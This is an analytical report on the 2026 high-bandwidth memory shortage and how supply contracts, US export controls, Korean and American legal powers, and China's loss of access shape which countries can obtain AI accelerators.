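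Qualification can disrupt the plan after the makers and designers have agreed on it. In January 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reported, citing industry sources, that Nvidia had given SK hynix about two-thirds of its HBM4 orders for the year, compared with earlier forecasts of a little over half (*SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders*, 2026). Two weeks later, TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to buy from all three makers, partly because no single one could meet the needs of its Rubin accelerators.

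SK hynix then had trouble with the tests. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) lowered its estimate of the company's HBM4 shipments for the year and expected to raise its estimate for Samsung. Nvidia could turn to Samsung because it was already testing Samsung's product. A smaller designer that had tested only SK hynix's HBM4 would probably have had to wait.

### Long-term agreements

The makers now also sell several years ahead through long-term agreements (LTAs), supply contracts that typically run for five years. In July 2026 SK hynix said it had signed LTAs with more than ten companies, which included purchase commitments and deposits (Kim, 2026, *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract*). By October it had 14 LTA customers, including leading cloud companies.

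The customer and SK hynix agree on a price range, and the price moves with the market within that range. The customer knows roughly how much memory it will get and the most it will pay. SK hynix has a buyer for the output of its new factories and holds the deposit as security in case the customer backs out.

Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines in them, according to Epoch AI. Krishna, citing a Korean newspaper in *Samsung's Memory Chip Production Capacity Is Reportedly Booked Until 2029*, reports that Samsung has signed long-term agreements with ten customers, is negotiating with ten more and wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70% of its memory capacity by 2030. Those contracts reportedly set minimum prices, and Samsung and its customers are also considering maximum prices and advance payments.

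Many reports say that the makers have already sold their output for 2027 and later years, but the reports mix claims of different strength. The best first-hand source is SK hynix's October 2026 earnings release, in which the company said that long-term agreements cover more than 50% of its total production capacity in both 2027 and 2028. That figure includes ordinary DRAM and flash storage, so it doesn't show how much of the HBM is under contract.

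On its investor call, SK hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which counts both volumes under long-term agreements and demand still under discussion with customers. The company thinks those discussions are very likely to lead to orders. 董 reports that it also said it had settled next year's HBM volumes and prices with its main customers.

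SK hynix's HBM for 2027 does seem to be sold out. For 2028 and 2029, "sold out" is partly a forecast, and the company has an interest in calming its investors and hurrying its customers. MegaObzor's *Samsung распродала всю память 2027 года выпуска* cites a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap that customers had reserved all of Samsung's HBM for 2027 and 70% of its DRAM. The evidence on Micron is weaker because it comes from DIGITIMES' unnamed sources.

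In October 2025 SK hynix expected supply to stay tight through 2027, but a year later it expected the shortage to last through 2030. The forecast could shorten again if spending on AI fell.

### The deals of 24 July 2026

The largest announcement about future supply came at an AI summit in San Francisco, where the South Korean government presented $950 billion of semiconductor cooperation over five years. TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) attributes about $750 billion of this to cooperation between SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, and Nvidia and other companies, including more than $500 billion with Nvidia alone. Samsung has a memorandum of understanding with Broadcom for more than $200 billion, which covers HBM, AI chip manufacturing and advanced packaging.

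TrendForce warns against treating these sums as guaranteed revenue, because the final amounts depend on prices, how much the customers buy, and whether the products pass qualification. The SK and Nvidia figure also includes data centres. SK's $750 billion comes to $150 billion a year, almost three times Bank of America's $54.6 billion forecast for the entire HBM market in 2026, which SK hynix cites. Most of the money must therefore be for other things, or for much larger volumes at much higher prices.

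South Korea also benefits from the same package. SK Telecom, which belongs to the same group as SK hynix, plans AI data centres of up to 2 gigawatts that combine Nvidia's Rubin platform with SK hynix's HBM4, and the first should open in 2027. A country that is home to a memory maker can negotiate memory supply and accelerators together. Countries without one have less to offer Nvidia in return for early delivery.

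According to TrendForce, customers who have no long-term agreement, or who want more than theirs provides, may have to pay more and wait longer. But TrendForce adds that suppliers and customers could renegotiate volumes and delivery dates if spending on AI disappoints. A latecomer could then get HBM that a large customer no longer wanted.

### What 100,000 accelerators need

Suppose a government wants 100,000 accelerators, each with eight stacks of 36 GB. It needs:

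100,000 × 8 = 800,000 stacks

800,000 × 36 GB = 28.8 million GB, or 28.8 petabytes (PB)

In May 2025 TrendForce (2025) forecast that the makers would ship over 30 billion gigabits (3,750 PB) of HBM in 2026. That now looks low, because newer estimates of 12 billion gigabits for Samsung and 18 billion for SK hynix add up to 30 billion without Micron. MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже* takes these estimates from the Business Times and gives them in gigabytes. They must be gigabits, since GMT8 Press' *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026* (2026) puts Samsung's expected 2026 shipments at over 10 billion gigabits.

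The 28.8 PB is therefore less than 0.8% of the three makers' annual output, or under three days' production. The government's main difficulty is getting a delivery date.

How long a national AI programme waits depends on where its HBM comes from. Suppose the programme approves the project in December 2026, each allocation starts in January, and the first accelerators ship two months after the first stacks.

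| HBM supply | First stacks | First accelerators | Wait from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already reserved for early 2027 | January 2027 | March 2027 | 3 months |
| From the talks on 2028 | January 2028 | March 2028 | 15 months |
| None before 2030 | January 2030 | March 2030 | 39 months |

Missing the 2027 round delays a buyer by a year. The last row shows what would happen if "effectively sold out through 2029" were literally true and no buyer gave up its place. A late buyer that got into the 2028 round might receive only 60 to 70% of its order, and the other 30,000 to 40,000 accelerators would slip to 2029 or later.

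A government that buys from Nvidia can do much better than the table suggests, because Nvidia already has HBM on order. If Nvidia still takes three-quarters of the supply, the 28.8 PB is about 1% of the memory it buys in a year. Nvidia could fill the order by making other customers wait a few days longer. So for most national programmes, Nvidia's goodwill matters more than a contract with a memory maker. But Nvidia has reasons to favour customers that place large orders year after year, and few governments do.

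A delayed national programme can still train a useful model, but it falls further behind the leading companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If both trends continue, a programme that starts a year late could train the model it originally planned with about 35% of the computation, but a frontier model would by then cost 3.5 times as much to train. Woodward and Rogoyski think that growth at the frontier may be slowing, which would make the delay less damaging.

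Designers can also spread scarce HBM over more accelerators. SK hynix confirmed in October that some customers were moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones, and the press named Nvidia as one of them. With eight 24 GB stacks each, 100,000 accelerators need 19.2 PB instead of 28.8 PB, so 28.8 PB is enough for 150,000 accelerators, each with a third less memory. SK hynix expects the denser chips of HBM4E to make up much of the loss. Using shorter stacks may be the quickest relief for a state at the back of the queue, because it doesn't require a new factory.

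### Price and lost supply

Governments could worry about paying too much for HBM or about not getting any. Akimitsu argues that the danger of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain is mainly the second. The argument uses a standard result about costs. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, then:

percentage rise in the product's cost = θ × percentage rise in the input's price

Gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. Chipmakers would hardly notice a tenfold rise in its price, but without it they could not make the chips that need it. Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals like gallium, then extends the conclusion to the whole AI supply chain.

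The argument doesn't fit HBM, because HBM is the largest part of an accelerator's component cost. Epoch AI estimates that its share was 63% in the last quarter of 2025, with 54 to 73% as the widest plausible range. If the price of HBM doubled, the components would cost about 63% more. By Akimitsu's formula, price should matter a great deal here.

How much of a rise in HBM prices reaches the buyer depends on the designer's margin. Suppose components make up a quarter of the selling price, which is about right for a company with a gross margin of 75%. HBM, at 63% of component cost, is then about 16% of the price. If the designer passes on only the extra cost, doubling the price of HBM makes the accelerator 16% more expensive. If it keeps the same percentage margin, the accelerator costs 63% more. A fixed budget that used to buy 100 accelerators would buy 86 in the first case and 61 in the second.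 Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use and don't pay themselves a margin, so a rise in HBM prices increases their costs by a larger percentage.

Price forecasts give a similar result without any assumption about margins. If the average price of HBM more than doubles in 2027, as TrendForce expects, the 288 GB in one accelerator will cost about $8,800, up from about $4,000 in 2026. That would add about $480 million for 100,000 accelerators. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of that size at $3 billion to $5 billion, so the increase would be 10 to 16%. Yonhap's report on Samsung puts the rise in HBM prices at 150 to 200%, which would add 24 to 32% on the same 16% share.

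A government that has committed $4 billion can probably find another $480 million. It cannot as easily make up a year's delay, because the makers assign quotas and agree on price ranges with customers they expect to keep for years, rather than simply selling to the highest bidder. For a rich state, Akimitsu's conclusion therefore holds for HBM, although the reasoning about small cost shares does not. The main risk is that the memory arrives too late or not at all.

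For a university or a poorer country, the distinction between higher prices and lost supply matters less. If its budget is fixed and accelerators cost 63% more, it loses 39 of every 100 it had planned to buy, even if no one refuses to sell to it.

### National programmes and frontier clusters

SK hynix expects "nation-level initiatives" to help drive investment in AI after the first wave of spending by a few large companies. So far, most of those initiatives are small compared with what those companies buy.

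The UK's national AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips with 96 GB of HBM each. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the European Union has planned four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each. Xinhua reported that in November 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven, for about €30 billion. That is about €4.3 billion per site, close to Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a cluster of 100,000 processors. They compare the European plan with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 550,000 current accelerators and is meant to reach a million.

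The table converts these numbers into HBM. It assumes 288 GB per accelerator except for Isambard-AI, and world output of 3,750 PB a year.

| Programme | Accelerators | HBM | Time the makers need to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 0.5 PB | just over an hour |
| Japan's project with Nvidia | 27,500 | 7.9 PB | 18 hours |
| One EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 28.8 PB | 3 days |
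| Seven EU gigafactories | about 700,000 | 202 PB | 20 days |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX | about 550,000 | 158 PB | 15 days |

Isambard-AI has 1% as many accelerators as Colossus 2. Britain could build ten more machines of that size without any visible effect on the HBM market. Britain's difficulty is that an order that small gives it no influence over Nvidia or the memory makers.

The seven gigafactories in the European plan would together have more accelerators than Colossus 2 has now, and a joint order of that size would be worth a supplier's attention. But each site would have less than a fifth as many as Colossus 2. Companies train their largest models on accelerators that work together closely, so seven separate sites would be much better suited to many medium-sized projects than to one frontier run. The sites will still depend on imported accelerators, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

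The Gulf states are planning on the scale of the large American companies. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, is aiming for 2,200 megawatts of data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 accelerators need 130 to 180 megawatts, so HUMAIN would have enough power for 1.2 to 1.7 million. These would need 350 to 490 PB of HBM, or five to seven weeks of world output in 2026. Nvidia could not fill an order that large by delaying other customers for a few days. HUMAIN would need a reserved share of Nvidia's supply for several years, and American approval to import the accelerators.

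## Who can cut a country off: the firms, their governments or the United States?

The memory makers and Nvidia control the queue for accelerators, but governments also help decide whether a country gets them at all. The government of the country where a plant stands can refuse an export licence or order the plant to serve someone else first. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

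### What the companies can refuse

A memory maker can't easily single out a country. If it stopped supplying Nvidia, every country that buys from Nvidia would suffer. Only a country whose own firms design accelerators is directly exposed, because if all three makers refused to supply those firms, they would have no other supplier outside China.

Nvidia could single out a country, because it knows who is buying. That country could then try AMD, or rent chips from Google or Amazon. All four companies are American, though, so if they all refused, the most likely reason would be an order from the US government.

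Companies also have little reason to refuse a customer that pays. The makers kept selling to Chinese companies until American law stopped them, and China is the only large country that has lost its supply. Companies have so far decided only how long a country waits and how much it pays.

### How American law reaches a Korean factory

Export controls normally apply to goods that leave a country's own territory. The United States also has foreign direct product rules, which extend its controls to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, the US Commerce Department first aimed such a rule at a single company, China's Huawei. In 2022 the department used the same method against Chinese organisations working on advanced computing, and it announced rules for Russia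 and Belarus within a day of the invasion of Ukraine.

The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, brought HBM under these rules in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). If Samsung wanted to ship HBM from South Korea to a Chinese accelerator designer, its lawyers would have to work through five steps.

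1. They check whether the product is on the control list. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,200 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 11 GB/s per square millimetre. An ordinary DDR5 chip manages around 0.1. Every HBM stack in production in 2024 was above the threshold.
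2. They check whether American technology helped to make it. It is enough if the factory, or a "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. The Bureau's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can bring a factory's output under American law.
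3. They check the destination. The HBM controls apply to China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. They also apply to companies with their headquarters or parent company in those places, so a Chinese designer can't avoid them by having the stacks sent to a subsidiary in Malaysia.
4. They work out whether the Bureau would grant a licence. For a Chinese company, it presumes that it will refuse. For a foreign company's operations in China, it presumes that it will approve.
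5. They look for an exception. American and allied sellers may ship stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre without a licence, under strict conditions. The designer must buy the stacks directly, they must go straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip must normally stay below the limits for controlled accelerators. At 110 square millimetres, the exception ends at about 360 GB/s per stack, a speed that new HBM passed around 2020.

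In practice, the second step exempts almost no one, because an advanced memory factory without any American machines would be hard to find. The Bureau wrote in the same document that it presumes every chipmaker has used at least one qualifying American tool. That presumption concerns a separate rule on chipmaking equipment for listed Chinese companies, so it doesn't formally cover HBM. But Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) reports that both Korean makers use machines from the American suppliers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials in their Chinese factories.

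Samsung is a Korean company, and American officials have no police powers in South Korea. It complies with US export controls because a violation could lead to fines and the loss of American machines, spare parts and customers.

Once TSMC has mounted a stack beside a processor, the HBM control no longer applies and the controls on accelerators, which cover more countries, apply instead. In 2023 the Bureau extended its licence requirement for advanced accelerators beyond the arms-embargoed countries to two further groups, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. A Saudi company could therefore buy loose HBM stacks without an American licence but would need one for powerful accelerators containing the same stacks. Nearly all countries buy finished accelerators, so the accelerator rules matter much more to most of them than the HBM rule.

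South Korea had little influence on the outcome. Three months before the rule, Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, told a Washington conference that Korean companies should use their HBM capability "for our own and our allies' needs", according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. The United States was consulting Seoul at the time but then acted under its own law. Its December rules on chipmaking machines exempted exporters in countries with equivalent controls. The HBM provisions contain no comparable exemption, so a Korean law on HBM would not have replaced the American one.

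### What governments can order their own factories to do

The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to stop a Korean company from selling high-bandwidth memory to China, but not to make a Korean factory supply American buyers. To compel deliveries, a government needs authority over the factory or the company.

South Korea has authority over the most HBM, because SK hynix and Samsung make most of theirs at home. The country's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic goods". Seoul bases that list largely on international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states decide which civilian goods with military uses to control. The American control on HBM did not come from that arrangement, so to keep HBM from a friendly country, Seoul would probably have to extend its own list or use emergency powers. It used such powers in 2020, when it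 ordered makers of face masks to sell most of their output through public channels and then banned exports. Doing the same with memory would cost far more, because chips are South Korea's largest export.

South Korea protects manufacturing knowledge under a separate law, which designates certain "national core technologies", including the design, production and stacking of advanced DRAM. A company needs the government's approval to transfer such a technology abroad if public money helped develop it, and must notify the government otherwise. The government therefore has a say in whether Samsung or SK hynix can make its best memory in the United States.

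The US government can issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company that receives one must fill it before its other orders and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. The power applies to companies in the United States, which limits its use for HBM. It covers Micron, but Micron makes very little of its memory there. It will also cover SK hynix's packaging plant in Indiana, but *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that mass production there will start in the second half of 2029, a year later than the company planned in 2024. The plant will also need DRAM layers from Korea. It is less clear whether an order to Micron's headquarters in Idaho would bind its factories in Taiwan and Japan.

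Nvidia might be a more useful target. It is an American company that has most of the HBM on order, and a priority order could put the US government's accelerators ahead of every foreign customer's. Priority orders have affected other countries before. In 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that American priority for domestic vaccine producers was holding up its supplies of filters and plastic bags.

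The European Union gave itself a similar power in the EU Chips Act of 2023. The European Commission can issue priority orders only after the member states declare a crisis, and only to supply critical sectors such as health, energy and defence. An order can bind factories with a special status under the act, and companies that agreed to take such orders in return for public money. None of the three makers has a DRAM factory in the EU, so the Commission has no HBM plant to give such an order to.

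| Government | Legal power | HBM supply within reach |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | export permits, emergency supply orders, approval of technology transfers | most of Samsung's and SK hynix's production |
| Japan | export licences | Micron's Hiroshima plant |
| Taiwan | export licences | Micron's Taiwanese plants and most advanced packaging |
| United States | priority orders | Micron's American plants, Nvidia as a buyer, SK hynix's Indiana plant from 2029 |
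| United States | foreign direct product rule | nearly all plants worldwide, but only to block sales to certain destinations |
| European Union | priority orders in a declared crisis | none |

Taiwan's position is stronger than its share of HBM suggests, because TSMC packages most stacks, whichever company made them.

### Washington's demand for memory factories

Since the United States can't order Korean factories to deliver, the Trump administration wants the companies to build factories in America. In January 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave memory makers two choices: "They can pay a 100 per cent tariff ..." (The Business Times, *Lutnick warns some South Korean, Taiwanese firms may face 100% chip tariffs*, 2026).

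A tariff on memory chips would currently miss most HBM, because stacks from Korea usually go to Taiwan for packaging and never enter the United States as separate memory chips. The tariff would fall on ordinary DRAM, or on finished servers if Washington included them. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, replied that Taiwan and Korea supply 80 to 90% of the American chip market, so a 100% tariff would probably double chip prices there. He also cited an earlier agreement with Washington, which KBS World's *Lutnick Warns S. Korean, Taiwanese Chipmakers Not Investing in US* describes as a promise that tariffs on Korean chips would be no worse than those on comparable trading partners.

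The Korean makers' usual objection to American factories is their cost. *U.S. threat of 100% memory chip tariff at odds with reality* (Lee, 2026) cites a Korean trade association's estimate that running a chip factory costs 20 to 40% more in the United States than in East Asia. The objection is weak at present prices. SK hynix has an operating margin of 80%, so its costs take 20% of revenue. If all of them rose by 40%, they would take 28%, and the margin would still be 72%. But a factory approved now would open around the time the shortage might end, when its higher costs would matter a great deal.

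In July SK chairman Chey Tae-won said that foreign governments had begun lobbying for memory on behalf of their own industries and now treated access to it as a matter of economic security. Until then, companies had absorbed the pressure. "Governments will start pressuring other governments soon," Moon quotes him as saying. Chey did not name any governments, and he had a stake in the claim because he was arguing for faster expansion at home and abroad. But Washington was already pressing Seoul in this way, and it pressed harder in the following weeks.

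In late June the Korean government announced that Samsung and SK hynix would invest more than 800 trillion won, about $565 billion, in the southwest of the country. About ten days later Lutnick publicly urged both companies by name to build memory factories in the United States. By August, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, memory factories had become a central American demand in talks on the $350 billion that South Korea had agreed to invest in the United States. Seoul had intended to begin with an energy project, and an official in the ruling camp complained that Washington had changed its demands. Talks on nuclear-powered submarines stalled in the same weeks, and officials in Seoul feared that the trade dispute was spreading to security issues. South Korea faced this pressure even though it belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

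In November the US Trade Representative, the president's trade office, determined that 14 economies, including South Korea, had built up excess manufacturing capacity at the expense of American commerce (USTR, 2026). It proposed tariffs on Korean goods of up to 15%, the agreed ceiling. This would add at most 2.5 percentage points to a tariff already in force (Korea Times, 2026). The rate could rise to 25% if talks failed or South Korea broke its investment promises. In early December President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies that do not build in the United States.

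The trade office singled out Korea's planned chip factories, which it said contribute to "a potential overcapacity crisis", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*. The complaint is odd during a severe shortage, and coming from a government that is asking the same companies to build more. Some Korean experts also expect a glut once the new factories open, but more factories in the United States would add to it just as much. The trade office also complained that Korean subsidies make the United States more dependent on Korean suppliers, and that concern explains the policy better.

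Seoul replied that companies and market demand drive the investment, and it is keeping its plans for four new factories. But South Korea has a lot to lose from a trade war. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now, brushes aside U.S. warning* puts the country's trade surplus with the United States at $102.3 billion for the first ten months of 2026, twice the figure for all of 2025, mainly because of chips.

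After almost a year of threats, neither Korean maker has committed to making DRAM in the United States. Chey said SK hynix was considering American sites on their merits, and dismissed Lutnick's demands as nothing new. SK hynix has been in talks with Intel about leasing part of Intel's planned Ohio factory, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. Tariffs may still lead to an American factory, but they haven't given Washington any extra HBM.

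### The dispute over SK hynix's Dalian plant

The United States has more control over the Korean makers' plants in China, because those plants need American machines and the Commerce Department must approve each shipment. SK hynix makes flash storage in Dalian. It also makes about 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi, according to Blocks and Files.

In 2023 the Commerce Department let SK hynix bring American equipment into its Chinese plants indefinitely. It withdrew that permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual licences, as The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026) reports. The licences limit the quantity of equipment and exclude anything that would expand a plant or upgrade its technology.

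Solidigm, SK hynix's American flash subsidiary, then planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash factories in upstate New York if Washington let it install more American equipment in Dalian. Revenue from the larger Chinese plant would help pay for the American ones. Solidigm wanted to put the equipment in an existing clean room, which SK hynix argued didn't count as building new capacity. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler would not allow more equipment for expansion.

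In early December Solidigm dropped its plan to build factories in New York. Washington had still not granted the licences to send equipment to China, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a slowdown in the flash market had also contributed, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*.

The dispute is about flash storage, but the annual licences also apply to SK hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi. If Washington stopped renewing them, the plant would gradually run short of parts. SK hynix would then probably have to replace the plant's ordinary DRAM with production in Korea, leaving fewer wafers there for HBM. The threat is powerful against SK hynix, but carrying it out would make accelerators scarcer everywhere, including in the United States.

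### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that as global networks grow, newcomers prefer to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

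Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman stress that a state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can use that authority.

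That condition helps to explain why the United States has more power over HBM than South Korea, where most of it comes from. American authority works through the machines and design software that HBM factories need, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has the rules and staff to use it. Both of Farrell and Newman's effects appear in the December 2024 rule. The presumption of denial is a chokepoint, and the exception for slower stacks lets the Bureau watch the trade. A seller that uses an outside packaging site must compare the number of stacks it sent with the number that came back inside finished chips. If the numbers differ by more than 1% and the seller can't explain why, it has 60 days to report the difference to the Bureau, with the name and address of the packaging site. The Bureau expected only about ten such reports a year.

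Unlike SWIFT, the HBM supply chain has essential steps under the authority of several different governments, including those of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A state that uses its step to cut others off can therefore expect other governments to retaliate with theirs. Farrell and Newman also predicted that targets would build networks of their own, and the American controls have given China a strong reason to do so.

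### What the makers themselves depend on

A memory maker can't produce HBM without foreign suppliers. The newest DRAM needs extreme-ultraviolet machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive material for printing, and Disco, also Japanese, dominates the market for machines that grind wafers thin for stacking. Much of the remaining equipment comes from the three American suppliers. The Dutch, Japanese or American government could therefore hurt the Korean makers by restricting equipment, even if it left trade in memory chips alone.

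A government can make supplies harder to obtain by tightening export licensing, as Japan did to South Korea in July 2019. Relations had soured after South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them before 1945. The tighter rules covered three materials that Korean chip and display makers bought mainly from Japan: photoresists (light-sensitive coatings), hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning, and fluorinated polyimide for displays. Exporters needed a separate licence for each contract, which could take up to 90 days. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. Japan denied that it was retaliating and cited concerns about South Korea's controls on sensitive goods.

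Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero that August. The chip factories kept running because the companies had stocks, Japan began granting licences within weeks, and Korean suppliers started to replace some of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 after relations improved. The episode is evidence that an input supplier can quickly frighten an entire industry, but weaker evidence that it can stop one, because Japan never imposed a full ban.

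The makers also depend on a few customers, above all Nvidia, which is large enough to dictate terms in an ordinary market. During the 2026 shortage, though, the makers can turn Nvidia down because ordinary DRAM earns them at least as much per wafer as high-bandwidth memory.

Nvidia may be able to change this balance with NVHBM, its common specification for HBM. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's NVHBM Could Give It More Leverage With Memory Suppliers* (2026) reports the semiconductor analyst Damnang's argument that Nvidia could switch orders between Samsung, SK hynix and Micron more easily if all three made memory to that specification. Nvidia would also have more influence over the base die. The makers would then compete mainly on the DRAM above it, and might have to pass on the savings from better yields.

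Damnang's two conditions are that more than one maker has to qualify and that the others need spare capacity to take over orders. All three makers have qualified for Rubin, so the first condition looks achievable, but the second does not hold during the shortage. The specification therefore seems unlikely to give Nvidia much more power over prices until new factories open.

A stronger Nvidia would not obviously help a government that wants accelerators. Nvidia might get more memory at a lower price, but one American company, which Washington can regulate directly, would then have even more say over who gets accelerators first. A country designing its own accelerators could also lose out if memory makers concentrated on stacks built to Nvidia's design and smaller customers had to adapt their chips.

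### The makers' case against intervention

The three makers want governments to stay out of the market. According to CSIS, they have argued that federal measures affecting prices or output could "distort" it and make the shortage worse.

Their best argument is that an order doesn't create any wafers. Suppose a government ordered the makers to produce enough extra HBM for 100,000 accelerators, or 28.8 million GB. At about three gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM, they would have to give up:

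28.8 million × 3 = 86.4 million GB of DDR5

That is enough for 5.4 million laptops with 16 GB each. If the government instead took the HBM from other customers, those customers would wait longer. Price controls could do more lasting harm, because the makers are funding new factories from current profits.

But the makers also oppose opening the American market to Chinese memory, which would give buyers more choice, so they are not defending a free market. Governments already shape the industry. The United States awarded Micron more than $6 billion for new factories, and the Korean government is promising chipmakers land, water and power. An order can't increase total output this year, but it can change who gets it. A hospital or a small country might reasonably want someone other than the suppliers to make that decision.

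Intervention would not necessarily help a country that wants to train AI, however. In the United States, the loudest calls for it come from companies that need ordinary memory. Nine industry associations asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to make sure existing capacity reaches makers of consumer goods, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio pressed Lutnick about the effects on carmakers. If Washington did as they ask, the memory makers would have to move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, leaving fewer accelerators for everyone.

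## What happened when China was cut off?

China was a major buyer of HBM until it lost legal access to supplies from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States announced its ban on 2 December 2024, after Chinese companies had spent most of the year preparing for it.

### The rush before the ban

Huawei, the internet company Baidu and several start-ups began buying extra HBM from Samsung early in 2024, according to *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (The Jakarta Post, 2024). One source told the newspaper that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders for Western accelerators, and that buyers knew the controls were coming because US officials and the press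 had discussed them for months.

Sellers had until 31 December to comply fully. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month, worth about $1.4 billion. Patel and colleagues put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks. At 16 GB each, that is 208 PB, or about three weeks of the three makers' 2026 output. Most of it was HBM2E, two generations older than the HBM3E then going into the best American accelerators. Huawei could still use it in its Ascend 910C accelerator, which takes eight stacks, so China had enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

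For a year, the ban hardly affected Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Engineers who took a 910C apart found processors from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. The shortage became serious in 2026, when Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile. Some foreign memory and accelerators have also reached China illegally, in amounts that nobody can measure well.

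### China's own HBM

By late November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, even though China had a strong DRAM maker in CXMT. CXMT made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, giving it roughly the same total capacity as Micron.

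CXMT is the Chinese company closest to producing advanced HBM. It has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese accelerator designers and planned to start limited production by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, the samples performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT is also building a $2.5 billion plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything.

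Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it. In March 2026 it launched a card with its new Ascend 950PR accelerator and 112 GB of this memory. Epoch AI doubts that the memory is HBM in the usual sense. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, half that of the older 910C, and in a picture said to show the accelerator, the memory modules are too far from the processor for HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities.

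If Epoch AI is right, Huawei dealt with the shortage partly by designing an accelerator, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. Huawei markets it for processing prompts, the part of inference that depends least on bandwidth. It saves its HBM for the 950DT, which uses the same processor but reads memory at 4 TB/s.

### Why CXMT is behind

Because CXMT cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, it prints its finest patterns with older equipment in four passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. CXMT can still make ordinary DRAM, and Patel and colleagues put it only a couple of years behind the three makers in DDR5. Lacking these machines will probably hold CXMT back more in later generations, as the cells get smaller.

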